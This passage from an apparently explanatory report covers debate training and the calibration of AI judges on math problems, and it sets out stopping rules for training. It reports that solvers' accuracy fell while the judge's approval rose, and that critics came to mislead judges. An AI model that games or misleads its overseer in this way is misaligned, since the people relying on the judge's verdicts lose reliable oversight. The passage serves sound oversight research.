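Debate improved on the baseline by only 2.1 points, about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on verified answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed close to its peak with debate, and the judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer. In the baseline, the verdicts matched the correct ones less and less as training went on, and the judge's approval of the solutions kept rising while their accuracy fell.

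A developer without verified answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so training that keeps its accuracy from falling matters more than the 2.1 points alone. The baseline result also means that a judge's rising approval isn't evidence of improvement.

In earlier tests, debate had shown little benefit when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Here the judge also had the whole problem and solution, which suggests that training brings out an advantage that a single round of judging may not reveal. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words, its verdicts deteriorated faster. Letting the solver reply to the critique partly made up for this, but gave no advantage with the standard judge.

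The success depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic won on almost every problem, so the verdicts were not a useful guide to whether the answers were correct. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to this unless developers restrict the players. However, a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake.

A concurrent study by Wells and colleagues also found that debate training improved the solver's accuracy, but in that study the critic increasingly misled the judge. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the easier problems in the Wells study, most of which the model could solve before training. That is plausible, but nobody has yet compared the two set-ups directly. So far, debate training has worked on one kind of mathematics problem, with a judge and a solver from the same model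 family. Kenton and colleagues did not test questions without a verifiable answer, where a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from one that is merely persuasive.

### When to check again and when to stop

A team should treat a calibration as a measurement of one judge, on one kind of question, with answers from particular models. Each change calls for a different check:

| What changed | Fresh check |
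|---|---|
| The judge or its prompt | Run it on verified cases that nobody used to tune it |
| The model being judged | Verify a random sample of the new model's answers |
| The subject or difficulty | Verify answers to a random sample of the new questions |
| A model is training on the judge's verdicts | Verify samples of its latest answers at fixed intervals |
| The human annotators | Have the old and new groups label some of the same items |

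*Whose Gold?* (2026) compared crowd workers with experts on answers from six models. The two groups' majority labels reversed on 29.8% of the items, yet both groups ranked the models in the same order, so a team that looked only at the ranking wouldn't have noticed the reversals. The 29.8% figure depends partly on how the researchers broke ties, because each group had only two people per item.

The same person's preferences can change over time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in only 68% of them. People may also become more demanding over longer periods. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) investigates this using votes on model versions that never changed. Verified factual labels stay valid longer, provided the facts don't change.

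When a check finds mistakes, people should review them and revise the judge's instructions. *PromptOps* (2026) describes this as a cycle in which newly confirmed cases improve the prompt and the revised prompt exposes further failures.

The team should set its stopping rule before it sees any results. Suppose it needs a judge that is right at least 80% of the time, and verifies 200 random cases after each change. It could require the judge to be right on at least 170 of them. A judge with a true accuracy of 80% would then pass only about 4% of the time, and one with 90% would pass about 99% of the time. A judge with 85% would pass only a little more than half the time, so a team that expects its judge to be only slightly better than 80% should verify more than 200 cases. If the judge fails, the team stops using its verdicts, and people label the cases until a repaired judge passes on a new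 sample.

A team can use the same rule to decide when to stop a training run. At each interval, the team verifies 200 of the model's latest answers and compares the results with the judge's verdicts. If the judge fails, the team stops training and returns to the last version of the model on which the judge passed. The team should also stop training if the judge's approval keeps rising over several intervals while the share of correct answers falls.
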